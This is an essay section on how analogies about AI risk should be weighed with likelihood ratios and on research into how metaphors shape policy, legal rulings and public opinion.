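If an analogy is weak evidence, how far it should change someone's mind depends on its likelihood ratio. This is the number by which Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds, as in the earlier calculation from base rates.

Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a superintelligence would be catastrophic puts the odds at 1 to 9. An analogy with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the odds to 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/11, or about 18 per cent. More analogies of the same strength would raise the probability quickly if each were independent of the rest.

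| Independent analogies | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 5 | 32 to 9 | 78% |

Five weak analogies can turn a mild worry into a strong expectation only if they are independent, and analogies about AI rarely are. The flooded anthill, the cleared forest and the ploughed-up valley of the locusts all assume that a superintelligence would care too little about people to change its plans. If it did care enough, all three would fail together, so it is better to count separate premises than analogies. Someone who has taken the shared premise into account after the first analogy learns nothing from four more that depend on it, and should stay at 18 per cent. If each of the four adds a little independent evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the probability rises to about 25 per cent.

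Reassuring analogies have the same weakness. Comparisons of AI to dogs, babies and loyal servants might each seem to halve the odds of a catastrophe, but all three depend on the assumption that developers can make a system that cares about people.

Likelihood ratios also explain Barnett's complaint about selective choice. A speaker who wants to frighten an audience can find a frightening animal whether or not AI is dangerous. The audience would hear the analogy in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and nobody should change their mind. For the analogy to count as evidence, the speaker would have to choose its source by a rule that could also have produced a friendly one, such as taking every case in which people have made or bred another intelligent creature.

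The figure of 2 is invented, and nobody knows how to measure the likelihood ratio for an analogy like the anthill. The calculation shows how a set of analogies can mislead, but it doesn't measure the risk.

### What analogies do to audiences

Policymakers and judges also use analogies, but they rarely weigh them by multiplying odds. In a 2023 review, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 ways people have described AI, including as a brain, a tool, an alien, an animal and a weapon. He found that such comparisons can influence a technology at every stage, from what engineers build and academics study to how politicians write laws and courts apply them. For example, thinking of AI as a weapon makes export controls seem natural, while thinking of it as a tool makes it seem natural to blame the person who misuses it. Maas warns against adopting any of these descriptions without considering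 its implications.

In June 2025, two American judges disagreed about an analogy in lawsuits that authors had brought against Anthropic and Meta for training models on their books. In the Anthropic case, William Alsup compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Two days later, in the Meta case, Vince Chhabria said the analogy didn't fit, because teaching children to write doesn't enable one person to produce countless competing works. The analogy affected the reasoning more than the result, since both judges ruled for the companies on whether the training was lawful. Chhabria did so because the authors had given him too little evidence of harm to their sales.

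The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. One version described crime as a beast ravaging the city, and the other described it as a virus. In one experiment, 71 per cent of those who read about a beast wanted tougher enforcement, compared with 54 per cent of those who read about a virus. Hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor when asked what had influenced them. Most pointed to the crime statistics, which were the same in both versions.

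Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four experiments that included a version with no metaphor. They found that reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, and that the metaphor made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported in 2015 that they found the effect again, and suggested that public opinion about crime had changed in the meantime. Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard's 2002 review of many experiments found that metaphors made messages slightly more persuasive on average. These results suggest a small effect that depends on the circumstances, so it would be rash to assume that one vivid sentence about ants can change a country's policy.

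No experiment published from 2024 to 2026 appears to have tested whether comparing AI with aliens, ants or any other animal changes what people believe about the risk. The closest is probably a 2025 study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. But those headlines made direct claims, so the study can't show what an analogy adds.

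This wouldn't be hard to test. Researchers could have one group read Hawking's anthill analogy, a second read the alien fleet analogy, and a third read the same premises in plain words. They could then ask everyone how likely a catastrophe is and what a superintelligence would be like. If Barnett is right, the group that read about aliens would be more likely to expect a machine that shared none of our concepts, even though nobody had told them it would be like that.
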